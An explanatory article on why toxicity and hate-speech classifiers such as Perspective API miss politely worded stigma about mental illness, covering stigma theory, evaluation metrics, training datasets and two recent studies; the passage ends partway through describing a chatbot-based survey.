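# Why toxicity and hate-speech classifiers miss stigma about mental illness

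## What is stigma about mental illness, and what does a toxicity classifier do?

Stigma about mental illness means labelling people with a psychiatric condition as different, attaching negative stereotypes to them, and treating them as lesser or shutting them out. *What is Stigma Attributed to?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists social isolation, discrimination at work and delayed treatment among the effects of stigma. A toxicity classifier is software that estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Websites use such classifiers to find comments for moderators to review, and AI developers use them to screen the output of language models. A hate-speech classifier estimates whether a text attacks people because of their race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic.

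Toxicity and hate-speech classifiers already exist and run cheaply over millions of comments, which makes them attractive for detecting stigma too. Whether they can detect it depends on what stigma is and what the classifiers compute.

### What the word covers

The ancient Greeks used the word "stigma" for signs cut or burned into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that other people would know to avoid them. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman applied the word to any attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that reduces its bearer in other people's minds "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". He put mental disorder among the "blemishes of individual character", along with imprisonment, addiction and unemployment. In each case, people learn one fact about someone's past and infer weak will or dishonesty from it.

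Goffman qualified this definition almost immediately. An attribute that discredits one person can be ordinary in another. Some Americans hide that they never went to college, while others, in jobs where few colleagues have a degree, hide that they did. Stigma depends on how the attribute relates to a stereotype of what such a person ought to be. Goffman also observed that people who discriminate often do so "unthinkingly", and that the stigmatized person usually holds the same beliefs as everyone else and so feels shame. On this account, people can express stigma without ill will, and the person expressing it may also be its target.

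Later researchers used the word loosely. Some meant the dictionary's "mark of disgrace", others a stereotype, others a score on a questionnaire about rejecting people. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, tried to tie the pieces together. In their definition, stigma exists when several things occur together:

- People pick out a human difference and label it.
- Widely shared beliefs link the label to undesirable characteristics (stereotyping).
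- The label separates "them" from "us".
- The labelled people lose status and meet discrimination, so that they end up with less.

Stigma also requires power. Patients on a psychiatric ward may label some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. Every other element of stigma is present, but the staff do not become a stigmatized group because the patients lack the power to turn their opinion into any disadvantage for the staff.

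Link and Phelan point out that the separation sometimes shows in grammar, since a person *has* cancer or the flu but *is* a schizophrenic. They also cite a 1987 experiment by Link and co-workers as evidence that a label alone can evoke a stereotype. The experiment used vignettes (short descriptions of an invented person). Half of them, chosen at random, described a "former mental patient" and the other half a "former back-pain patient". Respondents who thought mental patients in general were dangerous tended to reject the former mental patient, but this belief played no part in how respondents reacted to the former back-pain patient.

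Link and Phelan define stigma as a social process, and a single sentence can contain only part of it. An online comment can label people, stereotype them and separate "us" from "them", but the loss of status and most of the discrimination happen elsewhere, for example in hiring decisions or hospital budgets. Some discrimination involves no words at all. If a government spends less on schizophrenia research because the illness is stigmatized, people with schizophrenia are worse off even if everyone they meet is kind to them. Calling a text stigmatizing therefore means judging its part in a larger process, which takes more than checking it for bad words.

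### Beliefs, emotions and behaviour

Psychologists usually divide the subject differently. They call the stigma that other people hold or express public stigma, and they split it into stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination. *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* defines stereotypes as shared beliefs that generalize about a group and ignore the differences among its members, such as the belief that people with mental illness are dangerous or incompetent. It defines prejudice as a negative emotional evaluation, with examples that include pity as well as fear and anger, and discrimination as behaviour, such as withholding help or declining to hire someone. The sociologists' list later moved closer to this one when Link, Yang and colleagues, in *Measuring Mental Illness Stigma*, added emotional reactions to the 2001 components.

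Self-stigma occurs when a person accepts the public stereotypes as true of themselves. Structural stigma is disadvantage built into laws, policies or institutions, as in the research budget example above.

Stigma researchers commonly explain how beliefs, emotions and behaviour lead to one another with the attribution model, which grew out of work by the psychologist Bernard Weiner. Weiner argued that people who come across someone in trouble try to work out who is responsible. They feel anger if they hold the person responsible and pity if they do not, according to the summary in *Social Anxiety Disorder*, a study of how adolescent girls treat anxious classmates. The emotion then shapes what they do. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire* describes Weiner's theory as saying that people tend to help those they consider blameless and punish those they blame.

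Corrigan, Markowitz and colleagues (2003), in *An attribution model of public discrimination towards persons with mental illness*, applied this to psychiatric conditions and estimated the links from survey data. They asked 518 community college students about people in hypothetical vignettes. The answers fitted a chain with these steps:

1. The observer forms a view of what caused the condition and whether the person could have controlled it.
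2. That view settles how far the observer holds the person responsible.
3. The judgement of responsibility produces an emotion.
4. The emotion leads to helping, or to a rejecting response: avoidance, coercion, segregation or a refusal to help.

The same data showed a second route to rejection that does not depend on responsibility. Students who thought the person was dangerous were more inclined to reject him or her, whether or not they assigned any blame. Fear accounted for much of this effect and was a particularly strong predictor of support for coercive treatment. An earlier paper in the same line of research, *Familiarity With and Social Distance From People Who Have Serious Mental Illness*, illustrates this route with an imagined member of the public who says such people "are dangerous, and I fear them" and plans to avoid them because of that fear.

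### A landlord and an applicant

Suppose a woman with good references applies to rent a flat and explains to the landlord that a gap in her employment record came from a period of depression. The landlord can now label her as someone with a history of mental illness.

The landlord may ask himself whether she is to blame for her depression. If he decides that she could have pulled herself together, he feels irritated and sees no reason to do her a favour. If he decides that it simply happened to her, he feels sorry for her and, in Weiner's scheme, becomes more willing to help, perhaps by giving her longer to find the deposit. Or he may never consider whose fault it was, and pick another tenant because he expects her to be unpredictable and feels uneasy about living next door to her. Whether he turns her down out of blame or unease, she probably gets the same two-line email saying that the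 flat has gone to someone else. Sending that email is an act of discrimination, but nothing in its wording shows this.

The case is realistic. Link and Phelan give refusing to rent an apartment as a standard example of overt discrimination, and *Prejudice, social distance and familiarity with mental illness* cites studies from 1977, 1983 and 1995 as finding that people are less likely to lease apartments to those labelled mentally ill. Corrigan developed a questionnaire from the attribution model that includes a question about whether respondents would rent to a man called Harry.

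Questions of this sort measure social distance, which is unwillingness to have someone as a neighbour, tenant, colleague, friend or relative. A widely used scale has seven such items, and a higher score means a greater wish to keep away. People can express that wish very mildly. Meng and colleagues had a chatbot ask participants whether they would accept a tenant like Avery, an invented character with depression. One participant was willing to rent to Avery as a landlord but "might have to think more about it" if the two were to share the space. The annotators (the people who labelled the answers) marked this as social distance.

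If the landlord talked the application over with a friend, he might say any of the following:

- Blame: "She could have been over this by now if she'd made an effort."
- Fear: "I'd worry about what she might do on a bad day."
- Pity: "Poor thing, you can't expect her to manage a flat by herself."
- Social distance: "I wish her well, but I'd rather she lived somewhere else."

The sentiments that go with keeping people away vary with the diagnosis. In *Creating a hierarchy of mental health stigma*, Hazell, Berry and colleagues (2022) showed 665 people in the UK nine vignettes, each with a different diagnosis, and measured their attributions and their wish for social distance. Fear was associated with more distance for every diagnosis except obsessive–compulsive disorder. Holding the person responsible was associated with more distance only for schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder.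 For depression, the landlord's case, fear, anger and pity were all associated with more distance, but blame had no significant association. These associations come from a single survey of a mostly white, female, employed and educated sample, so they do not establish causes. They suggest that the route through blame, which gave the model its name, is the less dependable of the two.

The theory predicts that pity leads to help, so the result for pity fits it poorly. This may be partly because "pity" can mean either compassion or the condescension of "poor thing", which treats an adult as a helpless child. Researchers also use the word differently, and Meng and colleagues even use it as a label for *lack* of sympathy. Comparing figures for pity across studies therefore requires checking which meaning each study used.

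### From a text to a score to a yes or no

To build a text classifier, people collect thousands of texts, and annotators label each one, for instance as "toxic" or "not toxic". The software converts each text into a long list of numbers and combines these, using adjustable weights, into a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are meaningless. During training, a program compares each score with the annotators' label, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the classifier can score texts that no annotator has labelled.

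Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the software flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold flags more texts but does not change what the score measures, which depends on the question the annotators answered. If they judged whether a comment was rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, which is roughly what toxicity means here, the score estimates only that.

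People who object to using toxicity classifiers on stigma may therefore mean either that toxicity is the wrong thing to measure or that a yes-or-no answer is too coarse. A yes-or-no classifier trained on stigma itself would address only the first objection, while a classifier that rated toxicity on a ten-point scale would address only the second.

A binary classifier sorts texts into two classes. A multi-class classifier gives each text one of several labels, and a multi-label classifier can give it more than one. The difference matters for stigma because people rarely express one sentiment at a time. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) paraphrase a Reddit post whose author wants a woman with a history of alcohol problems kept away from the family, worries about the distress she could cause the children, and believes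 she would set out to hurt them. They label the post as social distancing, fear, and the attribution of a moral flaw. A binary classifier could only mark this post as stigmatizing, and a multi-class classifier would have to choose one of the three labels.

A researcher can also classify text without training a model on labelled examples, by giving a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o the text and an instruction to choose a label. The model's weights do not change, so the labels depend on how the instruction is worded. Meng and colleagues tried both approaches. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on 60% of their labelled interview answers, and they prompted larger models with the bare question, with one worked example added, and with the full guidelines that the human annotators had used. Baes and colleagues also tested adding decision rules, which are written instructions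 for hard cases, such as how to treat a text that only discusses stigma. A prompted model usually replies with a label and no score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and the only way to make it stricter is to reword the instruction.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Researchers test a classifier on human-labelled texts that it was not trained on. Suppose a classifier gives four stigmatizing texts scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and six harmless texts scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

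With the threshold at 0.55, the classifier flags three texts, two of which are stigmatizing. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are stigmatizing, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of stigmatizing texts that are flagged, here 2 out of 4, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so F1 is high only when both are high. Lowering the threshold changes all three measures.

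| Threshold | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.18 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier gets right, is a poor guide when stigma is uncommon. In the collection that Baes and colleagues assembled, 87 of 470 texts contain stigma, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 81% of the time and find none of it. Many papers therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. In the example, at a threshold of 0.55, F1 is 0.57 for the stigmatizing class and 0.77 for the harmless one, so macro-F1 is 0.67. This average gives small classes as much weight as large ones. In the corpus of Meng and colleagues, the 42 answers labelled "pity" count as much as the 2,232 non-stigmatizing ones,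 so a few errors on the 42 can change macro-F1 noticeably.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen stigmatizing text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it needs no threshold. The ten texts form 24 such pairs, and the stigmatizing text scores higher in 18 of them, so AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC can help explain why a classifier has poor recall. If AUC is high, the threshold is probably in the wrong place, and lowering it will recover many of the missed texts without too many false alarms. If AUC is close to 0.5, the score contains almost no information about stigma, and a lower threshold will flag harmless texts at about the same rate as stigmatizing ones.

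## Why would a toxicity or hate-speech label miss stigma?

A classifier estimates how its annotators would answer one question about a text. For toxicity, most researchers have borrowed the question from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. An annotator can apply that definition without considering whether the writer blames people for an illness or wants to keep away from them.

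Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but its annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. The scheme could therefore capture some polite prejudice, because a courteous remark can still make someone leave. But whether it does depends on the reader. A comment that calls psychiatric patients unpredictable may drive away a reader with schizophrenia and seem ordinary to everyone else.

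Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, give some evidence that the raters matter as much as the definition. They gave 130 people with disabilities a definition of toxicity close to Perspective's and asked them to rate social media comments, most of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). These raters judged the ableist comments far more toxic than three commercial classifiers did. Many of the comments were cruder than the polite stigma at issue here, and about a third contained open hatred such as slurs or threats. Still, raters who recognise condescension will apparently label some of it "toxic". We can't tell whether Jigsaw's annotators would have recognised it because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document who they were.

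Hate-speech labels require an attack on a protected group, and researchers disagree about which groups count. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, define hate speech broadly as communication that "denigrates" people because of their membership in a social group, and they include mental disability among the attributes they name. *DefVerify* (2024), which examines whether hate-speech models follow their datasets' definitions, presents two narrower definitions. The HateXplain dataset's definition lists race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, so an attack on people with schizophrenia would fall outside it, however vicious. The other definition includes disability but requires the text to insult the group or incite hatred or violence against it.

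### Five polite sentences

Suppose Sam has returned to work after treatment for depression, and his colleagues are talking about him. The table applies Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and the broad definition of hate speech that Yu and colleagues use to five things they might say. The verdicts are illustrations based on reading the definitions, and no classifier scored the sentences.

| Sentiment | Sentence | Toxic? | Hate speech? |
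|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | "I like Sam, but I do think he let it get this bad." | No. The writer gives a mild opinion. | No. The writer criticises one man's conduct. |
| Fear | "I'm sure he means well. I'd just be a bit nervous travelling with him." | No. The writer reports a feeling. | No. The writer attacks nobody. |
| Pity | "Bless him, we can't expect him to make his own decisions." | Arguable. The remark is fond in tone but disrespectful. | Arguable. The writer belittles Sam because of his illness, without hostility. |
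| Social distance | "He's lovely, but I'd rather share an office with someone else." | No. The writer states a preference politely. | No. The writer does not even mention the illness. |
| Coercion | "It would be kindest to keep him in hospital, whether he agrees or not." | Arguable. Some raters would find the proposal unreasonable. | Arguable. The writer would deny Sam a choice because of his illness, but does not insult him. |

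Blame, fear and social distance fall outside both definitions. Raters could disagree about pity and coercion, and a rater who sympathised with the speaker would probably not flag either. The narrower hate-speech definitions would exclude all five sentences, since none insults a group or incites hatred or violence.

The coercion sentence proposes the most serious harm of the five, taking away a man's liberty, yet it sounds among the most caring. Politeness is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a writer is recommending. Even a classifier that had perfectly learned to answer the question its annotators were asked would fail to flag most of these sentences.

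### What the training comments teach

Classifiers learn whatever patterns separate the texts that annotators marked as toxic from the rest, rather than learning a definition directly. One large public dataset of labelled texts, Civil Comments, comes from a commenting plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes it. Jigsaw later hired crowd workers to rate the comments. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and 8% of the 1.8 million comments were labelled toxic.

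If a reader had written the fear sentence about Sam under a news story, raters following their instructions would have put it with the other 92%. A classifier trained on the collection would have learned to give such sentences low scores. In data like this, polite stigma is likely to serve as an example of harmless text, which is worse for detection than having no examples of it.

Meng and colleagues blame the tone of the sources. They argue that social media discussion is polarized and inflammatory, and that classifiers trained on it risk relying on swear words and internet buzzwords. They raise this as a risk and do not test it, but other work shows toxicity classifiers leaning heavily on vocabulary:

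- The documentation of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", as Hartmann and colleagues report.
- Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.
- *Toxic Bias* (2023), a study of Perspective's scores for German text, describes earlier research in which rewriting messages with well-known antisemitic codes lowered their toxicity scores substantially.
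- Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective on simple artificial sentences. When they paired harmless sentences containing the word "gay" with toxic sentences that did not contain it, the toxic sentence scored higher only 57% of the time, little better than guessing. A later version, for which Jigsaw had added harmless examples to the training data, reached 84%.

None of these tests concerns mental illness. But they suggest that a writer who avoids the familiar words will often avoid a high score, and people who express stigma politely don't need those words.

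The criticism that datasets draw on heated sources applies to some more than others. Yu and colleagues found that 55% of hateful-communication datasets draw on Twitter, whereas raters judged most of the comments in Civil Comments to be civil. Calmer sources would not be enough, because annotators who judge rudeness will not flag a calm stigmatizing sentence wherever it comes from.

Changing both the texts and the labels seems to help. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes 274,000 toxic and benign statements that a language model wrote about 13 minority groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the hateful statements avoid slurs and profanity and sound polite. One example says that most members of a group are poor because they do not value education. Like the sentence about Sam, it places blame in calm language, but on a whole group. Human annotators labelled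 94.5% of ToxiGen's toxic examples as hate speech, and further training on the collection improved an existing classifier's results on ToxiGen's own test. People can thus recognise hatred without bad language, at least when a statement generalises about a group. A remark about one colleague or tenant gives them less evidence of hatred.

### How thin is the coverage of mental illness?

Meng and colleagues also complain that existing collections of harmful language lack coverage of people with mental illness as a target. They cite Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 492 datasets from papers published up to March 2022. Race was a stated target in 38% of these datasets, gender in 35% and religion in 32%. Yu and colleagues describe disability, class and age as rare targets. However, they treat disability as one category and do not count mental illness separately. Their review therefore supports the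 claim that disability receives little attention, which is slightly different from Meng and colleagues' claim about mental illness.

Several datasets and definitions do include mental illness or something close to it. In Civil Comments, raters marked which identities were mentioned in about 450,000 of the comments, and one option was "psychiatric disability or mental illness". ToxiGen's 13 groups include disabled people. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) tabulates the groups that dataset creators name, and one definition in it covers mental as well as physical health. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) pools several datasets whose target labels include cognitive and neurological disability. *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for judging explanations of hate speech, has the most specific list. It arranges target groups by platform policy and names depression, anxiety disorders,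 bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder and schizophrenia under disability.

So the claim is too strong if it means that nobody labels mental illness. But the existing labels often record something other than stigma. Raters for Civil Comments recorded whether a comment *referred* to mental illness, so they would mark both "My sister has bipolar disorder and runs a bakery" and "People with bipolar disorder shouldn't run a business." Researchers can use this field to find comments on the subject, and Borkan and colleagues used it to check whether Perspective treats such comments fairly, but it doesn't separate stigmatizing comments from the others.

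A subset of Civil Comments comes closer to capturing stigma. Raters labelled about 50,000 comments for covert offensiveness, with categories that include microaggressions (small, often unintended slights), sarcasm and "masked harm". These comments also have the mental-illness field, so a researcher could look for those with both kinds of label. However, TensorFlow warns of a possible quality problem in this subset, and the raters were still judging whether a comment was offensive. Phutane and colleagues found no public dataset of ableist speech when they began their study, so they collected 200 comments themselves.

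Adding more comments about mental illness to the training data would probably help a classifier catch more slurs against psychiatric patients. But the classifier would not learn to flag a comment wishing for a different office-mate unless somebody also changed the question that annotators answer.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

The office sentence is stigma only if Sam's depression is the reason. If the reason is that he whistles all day, the same words express an ordinary preference. Perspective cannot tell these cases apart. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it receives a short text without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so it gives the same words the same score in any context. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation omits. If a long post begins with sympathy and ends with a demand to keep someone away,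 the demand might not affect the score.

The annotators had little context either. According to TensorFlow's notes on Civil Comments, raters did not see the comment a writer was replying to. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, annotators judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had information about the context. Jigsaw's researchers knew of the problem, and a later subset of about 10,000 Civil Comments has new toxicity labels from raters who saw the previous comment.

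In conversations about mental illness, stigma may be apparent only when an answer is read with its question. The participant who "might have to think more about it" was answering a question about taking Avery as a tenant, and without that question the words express nothing in particular. Meng and colleagues gave their annotators the chatbot's questions along with the answers.

Context also determines whose view a sentence expresses. "People like that belong in hospital" can be the writer's opinion, a quotation the writer then criticises, or a patient's memory of what a neighbour said. Baes and colleagues call this distinction the stigma mode. A text can express or enact stigma, report it from the perspective of the person who suffers it, or do both. Of the 87 texts in which they found stigma, 49 only expressed or enacted it, 15 only reported perceiving or experiencing it, and 23 did both.

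A toxicity score doesn't distinguish between expressing stigma and reporting it. If a patient quotes an insult, the quoted words may raise the score even though the patient was the target. If the patient describes being rejected politely, the score may stay low. A moderator would usually want to remove the insult but keep the patient's account of it, while a researcher measuring how often patients meet stigma might want to count both. Neither can do this with a single score that reflects only the wording.

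### Are several graded scores enough?

These tools do much more than sort texts into toxic and harmless. Perspective returns separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack, severe toxicity and sexually explicit language. OpenAI's moderation service uses thirteen categories, and Microsoft's Azure service also returns several values. The yes-or-no answer is partly the result of users' choices, because they apply a threshold to one score and ignore the rest. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers commonly keep only the toxicity score and apply a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting which threshold they used.

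Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes, in *Profiling digital hate*, use several of Perspective's scores as indicators of two broader concepts, incivility and intolerance, instead of using one overall score for both. That should describe abuse in more detail, but the extra scores all measure kinds of abuse or crude language. *perspective package*, the documentation of a tool for querying Perspective from the programming language R, defines a threat as an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence, and profanity as swear words and other obscene language. Neither applies to any of the five sentences about Sam.

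Two of the definitions are wider. An insult can be a "negative comment towards a person", which on a literal reading covers the sentence that blames Sam. An identity attack can be a negative comment that targets someone because of their identity, which might cover the pity sentence. An annotator could therefore have applied these labels to some polite stigma. Only measurement can show whether the resulting scores respond to it. Meng and colleagues found that one group of stigmatizing answers, those about refusing help, had toxicity scores indistinguishable from those of harmless answers. No definition on the list covers fear of someone or a wish to avoid them. If none of the scores changes when a writer expresses such a wish, combining the scores will not reveal it.

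The best counterexample is a separate dataset, described in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues had crowd workers label about 44,000 comments as healthy or unhealthy and mark six further attributes, including dismissiveness, condescension and unfair generalisation. Condescension comes close to the pity in "Bless him", and an unfair generalisation can be a stereotype. A classifier trained on these labels might well catch some stigma that a toxicity score misses. But it would have no label for fear, blame or social distance, and it would not indicate whether the condescension was related to mental illness.

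A graded toxicity score also does not measure how severe stigma is. In the version of Civil Comments that TensorFlow distributes, a toxicity value of 0.3 means that 30% of annotators called the comment toxic. Perspective's scores are harder to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw adjusted them against a collection that was half toxic and half not, and that they correspond to neither severity nor agreement among annotators. A low score for the coercion sentence would therefore not mean that it was mildly coercive.

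A single label also merges different harms. Even if a classifier gave all five sentences about Sam a high toxicity score, a moderator who wanted to reply to the writers would still not know which of them blamed Sam and which feared him. Someone who fears a colleague may not blame him. Evidence about how rarely people with depression are violent might reassure the nervous traveller, but it wouldn't address the belief that Sam brought the illness on himself. Separate scores for fear, blame and the other kinds of stigma could solve this problem, but the existing scores distinguish kinds of abuse instead.

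### One company's definition becomes the standard

Perspective's definition has mattered well beyond Jigsaw because so many researchers adopted the service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. They sorted all but 18 critiques of the service by purpose:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Scoring the output or input of language models | 61 |
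| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the text used to train language models | 29 |

They say it succeeded partly because it was free, had Google's backing, and arrived when governments were pressing platforms to remove abuse. Once well-known benchmarks included it, researchers had another reason to use it, because they could compare their results with everyone else's. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

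Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers' working definition of toxicity narrowed to whatever scored above Perspective's threshold. Researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them. If Perspective gave politely worded stigma a low score, a new classifier could miss the same stigma and still be rated well. Some researchers also used the scores to measure hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging that these differ from toxicity. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, for example, counts a text from Civil Comments as hate speech if its toxicity value is at least 0.5.

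Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their position paper concentrates on documented failures. They also note that Jigsaw published more about its tool, Perspective, than most companies do, which makes its faults easier to find. They add that Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech models in realistic tests but still performed poorly. They criticize the tool for its vague definition of toxicity, its failure to account for context and its unannounced retraining. They also criticize the researchers who used its scores for purposes that nobody had validated.

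Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying it.

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use after the closure, because Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's labels. OpenAI's service has its own fixed list of categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two openly available models for screening text, let the user describe the forbidden content in a written prompt. A user could use them to screen for blame, fear or social distance directly, but would have to write a definition of stigma, which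 Jigsaw's annotators never had.

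## How much stigmatizing language do the classifiers miss?

The definitions of toxicity and hate speech suggest that classifiers will give polite stigma low scores, but classifiers can also learn patterns that those definitions leave out, so their performance has to be measured. The most useful figure would be the miss rate, the share of stigmatizing texts that a classifier fails to flag (one minus recall). Measuring it would require a sample of ordinary text, human labels for stigma, and a moderation service set to a threshold that a website would use. Four studies each meet only some of these requirements.

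### News and Reddit passages on six conditions

Baes and colleagues ran the most direct test. They collected 249 passages from US news articles from 2010 to 2025 and 221 from Reddit posts from 2012 to 2022. From each article they took the first paragraph that named a condition and the two paragraphs after it, and they kept most Reddit posts whole. They excluded texts that named more than one of their six conditions so they could tie any stigma to a single diagnosis. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students labelled the texts and settled disagreements by discussion.

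| Condition | Passages | Stigmatizing | of which news | of which Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 77 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Alcoholism | 78 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Autism | 78 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Depression | 79 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Schizophrenia | 78 | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| All | 470 | 87 | 38 | 49 |

The collection has only four stigmatizing passages on depression, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how classifiers handle stigma about that condition. It also has few examples of the polite sentiments that Sam's colleagues expressed. The annotators marked fear in two passages, social distancing in one and coercion in none. Most of the public stigma they found consisted of beliefs, such as the belief that someone is incompetent or has a flawed character.

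Baes and colleagues then ran four open classifiers over the passages. One classified general sentiment, and another classified sentiment towards the name of the condition. A third checked for hate speech, and the fourth, a version of Detoxify, scored each passage for toxicity.

For the three classifiers that return categories, the researchers used a chi-squared test, which compares the actual counts with the counts expected if the classifier's output were unrelated to stigma. The test gives a p-value, the chance of a mismatch at least this large if there were no relation. None of the three results was significant by the conventional threshold of p below .05. The p-values were .277 for general sentiment, .306 for sentiment towards the condition and .813 for hate speech.

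The sentiment results make sense because people writing about illness often sound gloomy, whether or not they stigmatize anyone. One harmless Reddit post, for instance, asks whether cannabis could lead to schizophrenia. A person can also dismiss ADHD as "an excuse", as one of the stigmatizing passages does, without sounding gloomy.

With only 87 stigmatizing passages, the tests could miss a weak relation between the classifiers' verdicts and stigma, so these p-values don't prove that the two are independent. If a hate-speech classifier flagged 13% of stigmatizing passages and 5% of harmless ones, a test on a collection of this size would fail to detect the difference about three times in ten. For hate speech, the counts were almost exactly what we would expect by chance, so a strong relation is unlikely. A modest relation is harder to rule out for the two sentiment results.

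### What an AUC of 0.60 means in practice

Toxicity scores are continuous, so Baes and colleagues used correlation and AUC to compare them with the stigma labels. The correlation was 0.064, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was not significant (p = 0.169). The AUC was 0.60, which means that a randomly chosen stigmatizing passage would have a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-stigmatizing one about 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

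With a classifier at 0.60, a moderator would have to read more harmless passages than with a useful one. The table gives rough estimates for three thresholds. These are only illustrative because they assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which real toxicity scores may not do.

| Stigma caught | Stigmatizing passages flagged (of 87) | Harmless passages flagged (of 383) | Precision |
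|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 138 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70 | 263 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 83 | 345 | 0.19 |

A moderator who read all 470 passages without the classifier would find stigma in 19% of them. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the stigmatizing passages, the moderator would still have to read 333 passages, and 21% of those would contain stigma. The classifier would reduce the reading by less than a third and miss a fifth of the stigmatizing passages.

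The two toxicity figures do not quite agree. The correlation suggests no detectable relation, but an AUC of 0.60 is unlikely to be due to chance. With groups of 87 and 383 passages, random scores would typically give an AUC that differs from 0.5 by only about 0.03, and a rough 95% interval for the observed AUC is 0.53 to 0.67. The two figures probably disagree because a correlation depends on the size of the scores, so a few extreme ones can dominate it, whereas AUC depends only on their order. Toxicity scores therefore seem to contain a little information about stigma, but far too little to use as a detector.

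### Would ordinary text give a better result?

It might, because Baes and colleagues did not choose all their passages at random. The first batch was random, and about 85% of it contained no stigma. To find more stigma, they used the language model GPT-5.2 Pro to flag passages as stigmatizing, then removed most of the irrelevant or clearly harmless ones. For the last batch, they looked for passages on which three other language models disagreed.

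Even after this selection, only 19% of the final collection is stigmatizing. Many of the 383 harmless passages are therefore probably ones that a language model had wrongly flagged as stigma, or that several models had classified differently. Such passages are harder to tell from stigma than, say, a news item about a new antidepressant, so the AUC could be higher than 0.60 on randomly chosen text. But the selection may also have raised the classifiers' scores, because stigma too subtle for GPT-5.2 Pro to detect was less likely to be included.

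The 87 stigmatizing passages also include 15 in which someone only reports having encountered stigma. A good toxicity classifier should not give a high score to a patient's calm account of rejection, but Baes and colleagues pooled these passages with the rest. A classifier might do better on the 49 passages that only express or enact stigma, but that is a small test sample.

The results also don't necessarily apply to the services that large websites use. The four classifiers are small, older open models. Their developers trained two of them on tweets, which are much shorter than three newspaper paragraphs. Baes and colleagues say that they did not try every possible system.

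### What people told a chatbot about Avery

Meng and colleagues avoided hand-picked cases by asking everyone the same questions and labelling nearly every answer. They recruited 684 people through two online research platforms. Participants had to be at least 21 and speak English as their first language. The researchers excluded anyone with pressing mental-health concerns to protect them from distress.

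Each participant talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes. The chatbot began with small talk about films and hobbies, then told a story about Avery, whose depression was affecting studies, work and friendships. It then asked seven questions in random order, each matched to one part of the attribution model. One was whether the participant, as a colleague or friend, would help Avery with tasks such as work projects. Another was whether a neighbour would be better off if Avery were separated from the neighbourhood and treated in hospital. The chatbot asked for reasons when an answer was very short, but not once the participant had written more than about 150 characters.

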